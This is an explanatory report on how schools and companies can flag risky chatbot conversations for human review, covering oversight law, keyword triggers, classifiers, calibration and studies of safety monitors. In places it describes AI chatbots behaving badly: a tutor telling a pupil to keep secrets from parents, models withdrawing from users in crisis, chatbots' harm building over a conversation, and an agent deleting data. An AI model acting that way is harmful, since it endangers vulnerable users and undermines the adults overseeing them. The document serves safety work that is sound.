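The European Union's AI Act sets detailed requirements for human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. The list reproduced by Media & Learning (2026) includes AI intended to evaluate what pupils have learned, including when the results steer their further learning. That would probably cover an AI tutor that marks answers and chooses the next lesson, but not one that only explains fractions.

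*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as amended, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions contribute to the bias.

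The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A school wouldn't meet this requirement just by adding a teacher's email address to a list of recipients. If the organisation has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

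These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the tutor, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Public authorities may have until 2 August 2030 for systems already on the market. The regulation also softened a duty that already applies, so organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

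None of this applies to parents, because the duties of organisations that use AI don't extend to people using it for purely personal purposes, as Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* explains. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also says that the Act doesn't specifically class text-based AI companions as high-risk, although a companion that infers emotions from a user's voice could be.

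In the United States, the most relevant laws are state laws on companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing relationship with the user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, although it names only eleven. All of them require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to make reasonable efforts to refer those users to a crisis service. Connecticut and Rhode Island also cover harm to others, while Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders.

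New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* gives the maximum penalty as $15,000 a day. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and Oregon's and Washington's take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. California requires operators to publish their protocols on their websites, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so parents can at least read what is supposed to happen.

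New York has also passed a law for minors that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars developers from designing chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

The companion laws share a duty to refer the user to a crisis service. Whether to alert a friend, parent or teacher remains largely up to the company or school. Most of these laws exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, so they may not cover a school's AI tutor.

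### A rule for a school's AI tutor

This example is for an imaginary secondary school with a counsellor, a member of staff responsible for child protection and a technician. The school also pays a crisis service to take urgent alerts when the building is closed. The time limits are illustrative.

| Category of concern | Severity | Time limit | Recipient | Act expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pupil describes a plan to kill or injure themselves or someone else | Immediate | 5 minutes | Counsellor, then deputy head if there is no answer; crisis service out of hours | Locate the pupil, get someone to stay with them, and call the emergency services if the danger is real |
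| A pupil hints at self-harm or violence, but may be joking or writing fiction | Unclear | 2 hours | The same people | Read the surrounding messages, speak to the pupil privately, and decide whether to call the family |
| A pupil says that someone at home is hurting them | Serious | 1 hour, and before the pupil goes home | Child protection lead, or crisis service out of hours; no alert to the household | Speak to the pupil alone and contact child protection services |
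| The tutor encourages self-harm, gives dangerous instructions or tells a pupil to keep a secret from adults | Serious | Software pauses the tutor at once; staff respond within 30 minutes | Technician for the tutor; counsellor for the pupil | Technician saves the record, keeps the tutor off and informs the provider; counsellor checks on the pupil |

The Tennessee girl's message could fall under either of the first two rows. It mentions killing and names a day, so one reader might call it a plan, while another who had seen the teasing would call it a joke. Under this rule, the counsellor would get the alert either way, but the disagreement would change how fast they responded. Since labellers often differ by one level of severity, it is safer to give neighbouring levels the same recipient. When staff are unsure, they can respond sooner without doing anything more drastic. A school in Tennessee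 would have to follow the state's reporting law regardless of its own rule.

Some conversations will match two rows. If a boy says he wants to die because his stepfather beats him, both the five-minute limit and the ban on alerting the household apply. If the tutor then gives him dangerous advice, the software should also pause the tutor, but only after showing him how to reach a person.

The last row covers conduct that a technician or counsellor can recognise without knowing how the model works. A wrong date in a history answer doesn't need an alert, because the teacher can correct it in the next lesson. The school could add a more exact requirement, such as including a crisis line's number in any reply to a pupil in crisis. Ordinary software can check this by searching for the number. When Lyu and colleagues gave a similar requirement to a language model acting as a judge, it flagged a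 missing crisis resource in 55 of 65 replies that already contained one.

Before using the rule, the school could ask two staff members to apply it separately to 50 invented conversations. If they often choose different severities but the same recipient, the rule may be good enough. If one would send a case to the counsellor and the other to the child protection lead, the school should rewrite the row that caused the disagreement.

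## Keyword triggers: how they work and where they fail

Once a school has written its escalation rule, software has to find the conversations the rule covers. The simplest method is a keyword trigger, which flags any text that contains a listed word, phrase or pattern. Schools, online forums and banks have used keyword triggers for years, so their faults are well known.

### Building the rule

Somebody has to write the list of phrases that a keyword trigger looks for. The charity Samaritans needed one for Samaritans Radar, a free Twitter add-on that emailed people when a friend's tweet contained a worrying phrase. According to PsyPost, researchers in Cardiff supplied some of the phrases after analysing the language of websites where people express suicidal thoughts. The developers then tested the app with 300 young people and changed the wording to remove some false alarms. The Independent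 reported that the list still included "help me" and "depressed", which people use every day without being in danger.

Before comparing a message with the list, the software usually normalises it by removing differences in spelling and layout that don't affect the meaning. It might convert the text to lower case, delete stray punctuation and change "k1ll" to "kill".

The rule also has to specify where a word begins and ends, because a search for "die" will otherwise find "diet" and "soldier". Discord's *Auto Moderation*, a guide to the chat platform's filter, explains that a keyword can match a whole word, the start of a word, the end of a word, or a run of letters anywhere. Moderators choose with an asterisk, so "suicid*" finds both "suicide" and "suicidal".

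When a target has too many variants to list, a programmer can write a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to match. Discord recommends them for deliberate misspellings and for text with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers. A rule can also require two words to appear near each other. For example, "pills" is a common word, but it is somewhat more worrying within five words of "take".

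Finally, the rule needs exclusions. FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, gives a good example in its guidance on monitoring staff messages, *Regulatory Notice 07-59* (2007). Brokers' emails often end with a disclaimer that the firm "does not guarantee" something. A search for "guarantee", meant to catch brokers who promise profits, would flag all of those emails unless the software ignored the disclaimer.

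### One rule and six messages

Suppose a school applies the following rule to its AI tutor. The software puts each message from the pupil or the tutor in lower case, and flags it if it contains any of these:

- the phrase "kill myself"
- a word beginning with "suicid", unless the message also contains "Romeo"
- the word "pills" within five words of "take" or "took"

| Message | Flagged? | Result |
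|---|---|---|
| Pupil: "I'm going to kill myself tonight." | Yes | Correct flag |
| Pupil: "One more fractions worksheet and I'll KILL MYSELF lol" | Yes | False alarm |
| Pupil: "Why does Romeo choose suicide in Act 5?" | No | Correctly ignored |
| Pupil: "Mum forgot to take her blood pressure pills again." | Yes | False alarm |
| Pupil: "You can have my guitar. I won't need it after Friday." | No | Miss |
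| Tutor: "Your parents don't need to know. Let's keep this between us." | No | Miss |

The rule flags three messages, only one of which needed attention, and misses two others that did. The messages were invented to show different faults, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how often each fault occurs in a real school.

Each obvious fix creates a new problem. If the school tells the software to ignore messages containing "lol", it will miss pupils who add "lol" to something they mean. If it adds "won't need it" to the list, it will get alerts about pupils who won't need a coat or a calculator. The exclusion for Romeo works in the table, but it would also hide "I've felt suicidal since we started Romeo and Juliet".

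### Where the words mislead

Pupils write about painful subjects for school, and a keyword trigger can't distinguish that work from a pupil disclosing a problem of their own. Natasha Torkzaban, a student in Lawrence, Kansas, told Lurye that her school's software flagged her for editing a friend's college application essay because the essay contained the words "mental health".

Jokes and idioms cause the same problem. PsyPost gave the example of someone who feels suicidal because of a boring maths lesson, and the British Psychological Society noted that people who aren't distressed often say they want to kill themselves. Samaritans Radar sent such tweets to lay overseers without review. Its wider problem was consent. Samaritans launched it on 29 October 2014 and suspended it nine days later, after people in the mental health community objected that it monitored users without telling or asking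 them. They also warned that bullies could use the alerts and that vulnerable people would start censoring their tweets.

Keyword triggers have trouble with negation. "I would never kill myself" contains the listed phrase "kill myself", so a designer might exclude phrases that follow "never" or "don't". But then the software would not flag "I don't want to kill myself, but I can't stop thinking about it", which a counsellor would want to see.

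Indirect distress, as in the message about the guitar, may contain no alarming words. Researchers treat it as a separate problem. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses a separate set of posts in which suicidal thoughts are only implied. Li and colleagues created that set by combining posts written by language models with human labelling. These posts may be tidier than what a tired fifteen-year-old would write.

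People also change their language once they learn what the software flags. They may misspell a word, use a symbol or give an innocent word a second meaning. Normalising the text and matching patterns will catch some misspellings. An innocent word is harder to catch, because adding it to the list flags everybody who uses it innocently, and by then the group may have moved on to another. FINRA warned in 2007 that a broker could defeat a word list by avoiding the likely trigger words or by putting the message in an image. The FCA's *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025), a British regulator's survey of eleven banks, found that some had added emojis, GIFs and terms that suggest staff are moving to an unmonitored app to their lists.

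An English keyword list also matches nothing in a message written in Polish, and translating the list word for word would miss Polish idioms. FINRA requires firms to be able to review messages in every language they use with the public. A school would struggle to meet that standard, because a chatbot may be able to converse in languages that none of the staff can read.

### What the AI said, or failed to say

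Most lists of danger words come from what people in distress say, so they are poorly suited to judging an AI's replies. A designer could add phrases such as "keep this between us", but the AI can say the same thing in many other ways.

Keyword triggers cannot flag a question that the AI never asked, even when leaving it out is harmful. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested a method for rating how chatbots handle users at risk of suicide. A language model acting as judge gave 90 ratings on whether the chatbot had confirmed the user's risk. Half were "High Potential for Harm" because the chatbot had not established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Software can check for a missing crisis line number, but this helps only if it has first recognised that the user is suicidal.

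A basic keyword trigger reads one message at a time, so it can also miss problems that develop over many. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), therapists and AI safety researchers tested OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. As users disclosed more risk factors, the model appeared to withdraw from them and often failed to acknowledge what they had said. Any one of these replies might look merely brief, so a reader would have to compare it with earlier ones to see that the chatbot was becoming more distant as the danger grew.

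### The Lawrence, Kansas, case

In late 2023, the Lawrence school district ran two monitoring systems at once. It already had a simple keyword filter, and in August it bought three years of Gaggle for $162,000. Gaggle went live across the district on 20 November. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district* gives the district's figures for the following weeks, less than a month in total.

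| System and event | Number |
|---|---|
| Old filter: keyword detections | 546,572 |
| Gaggle: detections | 408 |
| Gaggle: alerts sent to staff | 188 |
| Gaggle: alerts in the most urgent category | 9 |

Gaggle sorted its detections into three levels. At the lowest level, it recorded minor matters such as swearing without alerting anyone. The middle level, "Questionable Content", sent a non-urgent alert to the school's administrators and accounted for about 95% of the 188. The top level, "Potential Student Situations", covered signs of suicide, violence and other serious problems, and triggered an immediate phone call, text and email.

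Staff still felt overwhelmed by alerts. Many had expected them only rarely but received them at all hours. The district had put mental health staff on the contact lists without training them, so some did not know what the notifications were. Even those who understood an alert could do little about possible suicidal thoughts until they had spoken to the parents, because state law required parental consent for a mental health evaluation. On 1 December, a high school briefly locked down over language in a student's email account that officials then decided was not a threat. Ten days later, Superintendent Anthony Lewis apologised to staff, though he also said the district believed some alerts had saved students' lives.

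These figures can't show that AI beats keywords because they were counted at different stages of review. The old filter's 546,572 detections were matches that somebody still had to review, while Gaggle's 188 alerts had already been through Gaggle's own checks. The two systems may also have scanned different material.

Gaggle may itself have relied on keywords. The district's technology director, David Vignery, told the high school's student newspaper, The Budget, that Gaggle flagged content only when it picked up a keyword (*Is AI the answer?*, 2023). A Gaggle employee then read the context and decided whether the threat was credible. The Journal-World described a mixture of AI and human moderators. Much of the reduction may therefore have come from people reading the messages.

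Most importantly, nobody counted the cases the systems missed. The district's spokesperson said that a large majority of the old filter's detections were false because it couldn't determine context. That is plausible, but a system that flagged nothing would have looked even better on these counts. Gaggle also graded the nine urgent alerts itself, and the figures don't show how many of those students were in danger.

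The case does show that raw keyword matches are too numerous to use as alerts. One person spending ten seconds on each would need about 1,500 hours, or 38 working weeks, to read 546,572 of them.

Gaggle's precision was still low after the system had settled in. Officials at these schools later judged almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts to be nonissues. Some false alarms also did harm before anyone at the school could correct them. Gaggle flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them, and the school called the students to the principal's office. Students who had kept copies could show that the software was wrong, and the district later adjusted its settings.

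Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, alleging unconstitutional searches of their work. Their most serious allegation for an escalation system, reported in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025), is that Gaggle often intercepted messages asking for help with mental health before they reached the intended teacher, counsellor or parent. If so, the software sometimes blocked the kind of contact it was supposed to bring about.

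After the students sued, the district dropped Gaggle. Its replacement, ManagedMethods, cost $14,700 for the school year, a saving of about $38,700, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025) noted that the new product appears to use AI without human reviewers. If Gaggle's employees were removing many false alarms, the district's own staff may now have to do that work, which would reduce the saving.

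Student journalists asked for records about the change and waited months for them. A federal judge ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees over the delay (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*). The main case is due before a jury in January 2027.

### When nobody maintains the list

Brokerage firms have used word lists longer than schools have, and their regulator, FINRA, punishes them for bad ones. It fined Raymond James Financial Services $2 million after finding that millions of emails had escaped meaningful review over nine years. The firm's list wasn't designed to catch some kinds of misconduct that the firm should have expected from its own disciplinary history. The firm also didn't test the list periodically and had too few people to read the emails it flagged. FINRA found that the firm had focused on reducing false positives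 when it should have been checking that the system caught problems. A school under pressure from exhausted staff could easily make the same mistake, because staff complain about false alarms but nobody sees the conversations that the list fails to flag.

Smaller firms have failed in simpler ways. FINRA (2024) fined Landolt Securities $25,000, partly because the firm didn't regularly review or update its keywords. According to Vigilant's *Failure of Properly Implementing WSPs* (2024), another firm used its own name as a keyword, and the name appeared in almost every email.

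These are disciplinary cases, so they show how lists fail but not how often. But FINRA has never told firms to stop using word lists. Its 2007 guidance suggests combining them with a random sample of messages, which can turn up problematic ones that contain none of the listed words.

### What keywords do well

A keyword trigger takes almost no computing power and can check a message before the AI replies. It also gives the same result every time for the same message, whereas two trained people may disagree about it.

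People can also inspect a plain word list. Ronald Gordon-Ross, a Lawrence school board member and software developer, said the district needed to understand Gaggle's algorithm better to filter out needless alerts. With a word list, he could have found the phrase responsible and deleted it. This conflicts somewhat with FINRA's advice to keep lists confidential so that staff can't evade them. A school could reasonably let board members and counsellors read the list, while telling pupils only what kinds of danger it covers.

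Keywords work best for finding text with a fixed form, such as a person's name, a project's code name, an account number or an explicit statement like the first message in the table. They are useful for supervising AI agents because the standard commands for deleting a database take only a few forms, so software can hold any matching command until a person approves it. The check takes a fraction of a second, which matters because an agent can wipe out a company's data in nine seconds. The agent might still delete the data by another route, so the company should also restrict its access.

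Forums use keyword lists even though they are imperfect. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reported that Reddit's automatic moderator saved volunteers time but left them to correct its mistakes. Discourse's guide to watched words describes forum software that can hold a newcomer's first post for staff approval if it contains a listed word. A mistaken match there usually just delays the post, which is much easier to put right than a mistaken midnight call to a parent. A list can be used similarly in escalation if a match only sends the message on for a closer check, as in one telehealth system that used keywords as its first stage.

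## Semantic flagging: how models score what a conversation means

Semantic flagging uses a model that scores what text means in context, so it may recognise "You can have my guitar. I won't need it after Friday" as a possible goodbye. The score usually runs from 0 to 1. Designers can produce it by training a classifier, comparing the text with past cases, or giving a language model a written policy.

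### Training a classifier on examples

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. To build one, people label thousands of messages as needing attention or not. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores are close to those labels. The trained model then gives each new message a score for each category. Anthropic uses a small classifier to scan active conversations on Claude.ai for signs of suicide and self-harm.

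According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples because it never receives the written version. If nobody in the examples gives away a treasured possession, the guitar message may get a low score. Classifiers are fast and cheap to run, but changing the rule means labelling new examples and training the model again. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still be more accurate than its newer model that reads a policy.

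### Comparing a message with past cases

An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share few words, so the guitar message might land close to an old message from a pupil who was giving away her bike. Software usually compares two embeddings, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

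A value of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common.

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and tested on posts that stir up hostility between men and women. One model picks out the suspicious passages in a post and summarises its main claim, and another turns the result into an embedding. Software then finds the 16 closest cases in a library of 40,000 past decisions. Each case that is similar enough to the new post counts as one vote for its own label, and the post gets the label with the most votes. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person.

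Staff change the rule by editing the library. A school that no longer wanted alerts about pupils who joke about worksheets could relabel those old cases, and the change would take effect without retraining the model. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50,000 posts, including 10,000 whose labels changed when the policy changed. They reported precision of up to 86.8% and sensitivity of up to 90.1% across the two policies. But they first had to train the summarising model on 100,000 annotated posts, and if a school started with 50 past cases, most new messages would resemble none of them.

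### Giving a language model the policy

Designers can also give a language model the escalation rule in writing. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a written policy and a message or whole conversation, and returns a decision with its reasoning. To get a score, the designer can use the probability the model assigned to the answer "flag", or ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

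Changing the rule is as easy as editing a document. OpenAI recommends the method when a danger is new, when the distinctions are subtle, or when there are too few examples to train a classifier. However, it is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total.

The wording of the policy matters too. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. A model averaged 0.68 with no policy and 0.75 with one that software had drafted from web sources. Policies written entirely by people did best overall.

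A model may also ignore the policy and flag whatever generally seems offensive. *CoPE* (2025), a small model for labelling content, was trained on policies that contradicted each other to prevent this. The same text needed different labels under different policies, so the model could label it correctly only by following the policy it was given.

| Design | Input | Output | Cost of each check | How to change the rule |
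|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | The text | A score for each category | Low | Label new examples and retrain |
| Embedding similarity | The text and a library of past cases | Similarity scores, or a vote among the closest cases | Low, unless another model has to summarise the text first | Add, remove or relabel cases |
| Language model with a policy | The text and the written policy | A decision, often with reasons and a confidence score | High | Edit the policy |

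### What a score of 0.2 should mean

A score is calibrated if it matches how often conversations with that score turn out to need attention. Among 100 conversations scored 0.2, about 20 should need it. If only two do, the score exaggerates the risk tenfold, and a parent who reads "20% risk" in an alert will be more frightened than they should be.

Researchers often measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the model's decisions into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

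ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven public collections. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu largely corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts each score to log-odds, divides by a single number T and converts it back. The best T varied by model from 2.7, which lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.85, to 9.0, which lowers it to 0.62. The correction cut calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of what it had been.

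Temperature scaling doesn't change how a model ranks cases, so it can't make the model better at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. OLMo-2-7B, one of the best-calibrated models Hu tested, missed 54% of the harmful items, while Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones. These were small models from 2024. The newer gpt-5.4-mini did much better, but still missed 19% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones.

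Models built specifically for moderation were better calibrated on average and raised fewer false alarms, but some missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also found that two leading moderation models, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, classified well but gave unreliable scores.

A school should also check calibration on its own conversations. If a score of 0.9 correctly indicates a 90% risk on a test set where half the items are harmful, the same score indicates a risk of only about 8% at a school where one conversation in 100 needs attention.

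### Message, conversation or account

The guitar message would be less ambiguous if the pupil had written an hour earlier that everyone would be better off without him. A model that reads one message at a time can't use the earlier message. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports a similar weakness in chatbots, which often handle single crisis messages well but struggle over many turns.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, who explained a private code. Shapes stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of danger. Black meant intense thoughts, and red meant being about to act. When the user later wrote only in symbols, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag the messages, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

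Reading whole conversations also makes it easier for people to agree on the right answer. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026), five psychologists labeled 662 simulated conversations. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance, as kappa does), was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual turns. They usually agreed that there was a risk but sometimes disagreed about when it appeared. Another measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1, was higher for turns (0.88) than for conversations (0.80), perhaps because it is less sensitive to how rare risky turns are.

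Areias and colleagues tested a system in which a classifier reads each message along with the earlier ones, and a language model then checks whatever the classifier flags. In conversations where a language model played the patients, sensitivity was 0.92 and specificity was 0.85, with no clear decline in longer conversations. Most of the researchers work for Sword Health, which developed the system.

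Some dangers only become visible across several conversations. A user might say on Monday that they hate a colleague, then ask a seemingly harmless question about the colleague's address on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT connects the two using safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that OpenAI keeps for a limited time. In difficult internal tests across several conversations, the summaries improved the rate of safe replies by 39% for suicide and self-harm, and by 52% for harm to others.

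Those tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not whether anyone got an alert. OpenAI also rated the summaries for factual accuracy, and they averaged 4.34 out of 5. A mistake in a summary could affect how ChatGPT treats a user in later conversations. If a school kept similar notes, a pupil's joke in September could make an innocent question in October look suspicious, so the notes would need to expire, and staff would need to be able to correct them.

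### Choosing when to raise the alert

Software that scores a conversation after every turn also has to determine when to send an alert. Waiting gives it more evidence but leaves the person who gets the alert less time to act. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, studied this problem in customer support chats, appointment bookings, appeals for charity donations and two kinds of task for AI agents. They counted an interaction as a failure if, for example, the customer's problem remained unsolved or the agent didn't finish its task.

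Three language models rated how relevant each turn in the failed interactions was to the outcome. Depending on the dataset, only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns were highly relevant, and on average the first one came 59% to 84% of the way through. In a customer support chat of 20 turns, about one turn would be highly relevant, and it would come around turn 15. People who checked 50 of the interactions found the same pattern.

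This makes it hard to train an early warning system. The standard approach takes every partial conversation that later failed and labels it a failure, even if it contains nothing yet but "Hello, how can I help?" Baidya and colleagues instead trained a model to work out which turns mattered. It gives each turn k a risk score s_k and a weight π_k, with the weights adding up to 1, and estimates the risk of the whole conversation as:

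r = Σ π_k s_k

Training adjusts the scores and weights until r predicts how the finished conversations turned out, so nobody has to label individual turns. During a live conversation the later turns don't exist yet, so another part of the system estimates the weights from the turns so far. The system combines this evidence with the standard prediction. On the customer support chats, this raised the best accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3% without changing the simple rule for raising an alert.

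A separate component then replaces that simple rule and decides after each turn whether to raise an alert or wait. The researchers trained it to maximise:

α × (reward for a correct prediction) − (1 − α) × (cost of delay)

With a low α, the system raises alerts sooner and makes more mistakes than with an α close to 1, where it waits for stronger evidence. The operator can change α without retraining, so a company could choose a low value for an agent that handles payments and a higher one for an agent that books meeting rooms.

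The system balanced accuracy and speed better overall than prompting a large language model to assess the conversation after every turn, although the large model was more accurate on one of the agent tasks. It was also more than 1,000 times cheaper per decision than GPT-5.2. But it must be trained on past outcomes, and its smallest training set had 813 interactions. No school has hundreds of conversations that it knows ended in a crisis. The training also treated a false alarm and a miss as equally bad, which may be reasonable for an unsolved billing problem but not for a suicidal teenager.

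### A near-perfect score on simulated messages

The health technology company Verily built a filter for mental health crises by giving a language model detailed instructions. The filter first detects whether a message shows a crisis, then identifies the type, such as suicide, abuse, psychosis or an eating disorder. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half described crises, and half covered everyday health matters such as appointments, insurance and diet.

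They also tested two general-purpose moderation models, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA. They then repeated the comparison on 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA dataset, relabelled by clinicians.

| System | Sensitivity, simulated messages | Specificity, simulated messages | Sensitivity, second dataset | Specificity, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily's filter | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.859 |
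| OpenAI's moderation model | 0.419 | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| NVIDIA's moderation model | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

On the simulated messages, Verily's filter missed 9 of 900 crises and raised 7 false alarms. OpenAI's model raised one false alarm but missed 523 crises. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's model because its categories don't cover every type of crisis in the test. The share of crises OpenAI's model caught more than doubled on the second dataset, which focused on suicide and self-harm.

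The simulated messages were also easy to classify. Just over 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly, in words such as "I want to kill myself", and the harmless ones were mostly about topics such as lab results. The two clinicians who labelled the messages agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.99), far more than the trainees who rated severity in the study by Lyu and colleagues. Both clinicians worked for Verily, as did eight of the nine authors.

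On the second dataset, the filter still caught nearly all the crises but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless messages, compared with less than 1% on the first. The higher rate is a better indication of how the filter might handle a pupil's essay about *Romeo and Juliet*. Nelson and colleagues recommend using the filter for screening, with people checking its alerts.

Both tests used single messages, and errors add up over a conversation. Even with a specificity of 0.992, the filter would flag at least one message in about a third of harmless 50-message conversations if it checked every message and its mistakes were independent. Its mistakes would probably cluster in certain conversations, so the share would be lower. A buyer still needs to know whether the advertised specificity applies to messages or to conversations.

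### Tests on real conversations

Tests of Ash on real conversations are probably the best evidence so far on how semantic flagging works in ordinary use. Ash's safety classifier uses embeddings to pick out messages that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a language model then checks them. Stamatis and colleagues examined 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research.

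They had another language model judge each conversation four times. Psychologists then read the conversations that this model flagged but the classifier had not, and confirmed that 80 were about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them, so most of these users still got some help. But a system that relied on the classifier to alert a friend would not have sent an alert for any of these 80 conversations.

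The judge and the classifier both flagged another 456 conversations, which the psychologists did not check. Even if all of those flags were correct, the classifier caught at most 85% of the relevant conversations that the judge found.

In a separate check of the judge, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones the software had flagged, and found six that mentioned suicide or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless ones. With only six cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Several authors work for Slingshot AI, and people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't.

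### Accuracy or a traceable reason

A parent who gets an alert may ask why, and a language model's answer can be hard to check. Lyu and colleagues compared two ways of using the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, to check a chatbot's replies. In one, the model judged whether each reply broke a set of safety rules. In the other, it only answered fifteen factual questions about the conversation, such as whether the user had mentioned a lethal means. Ordinary software then added a sixteenth fact by searching the reply for the American crisis and emergency numbers, 988 and 911, and applied the fixed rules that the two clinical psychology trainees had settled on.

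The two methods reached the same outcome in only 104 of 294 conversations. The researchers could check both methods against the trainees' labels on one rule, which requires a reply to include a crisis resource when the user needs one. Of 81 conversations where the trainees' labels showed no violation, the judge wrongly flagged 23 (28.4%) and the fixed rules wrongly flagged 39 (48.1%). Each method missed two of the 13 real violations. On a separate group of 50 harmless conversations, the judge blocked 4 replies and the fixed rules blocked 22.

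The judge was more accurate, but some of its mistakes were bizarre, including the 55 replies it faulted for lacking a crisis resource that they contained. When the researchers asked the same model, as a factual question, whether those replies contained a crisis resource, its answer was yes for 54 of them. Letting the judge explain its reasoning hardly helped, and it still made the mistake 54 times. The judge was at a disadvantage because it didn't have the result of the text search, but nothing in the rules justified its verdicts. A model's explanation is therefore weak evidence that it applied the rule correctly.

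With fixed rules, staff can trace each verdict to the facts and the rule that produced it. If a fact is wrong, they can reword the question to the model. If the facts are right but the verdict seems wrong, they can change the rule and see which other verdicts would change. For instance, one trainee decided that self-injury without suicidal intent should also require a crisis resource. When the researchers applied the new rule to the facts they had already collected, five of the 294 outcomes changed.

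A traceable verdict can still be wrong, because a language model supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts. Nobody has tested whether the record helps an independent auditor find mistakes. A false alarm rate of 48% is also a lot to accept in exchange for a clear explanation. The fixed rules need better facts before they could send alerts to parents. Until then, a designer could use the judge and give it the result of the text search.

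### Flagging what the AI did

Fixed rules are more promising when an AI agent's actions leave an exact record. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether agents follow rules such as getting the user's consent before acting. The monitor caught every violation and raised no false alarms on harmless conversations, but the test assumed it received correct facts. A log can show whether an agent issued a refund, but not whether the customer's "fine, whatever" counted as consent.

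Harm in ordinary conversation is harder to reduce to facts, and it often builds up gradually. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated conversations between chatbots and vulnerable users, and found that the chatbots' concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on. Some chatbots got steadily worse, some went wrong early and stayed that way, and others recovered. A monitor that scored only the latest few replies could miss an early lapse followed by a recovery.

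The monitor should also score the AI separately from the user. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) does this in simulated conversations of 20 turns. A language model grades the user's risk after each of their messages, from none to an actual suicide attempt. It then grades whether the chatbot recognised that risk and notes harmful behaviour such as giving instructions or discouraging contact with other people. A school's software could use the user's score to decide whether to alert the counsellor and the chatbot's score to decide whether to alert the technician.

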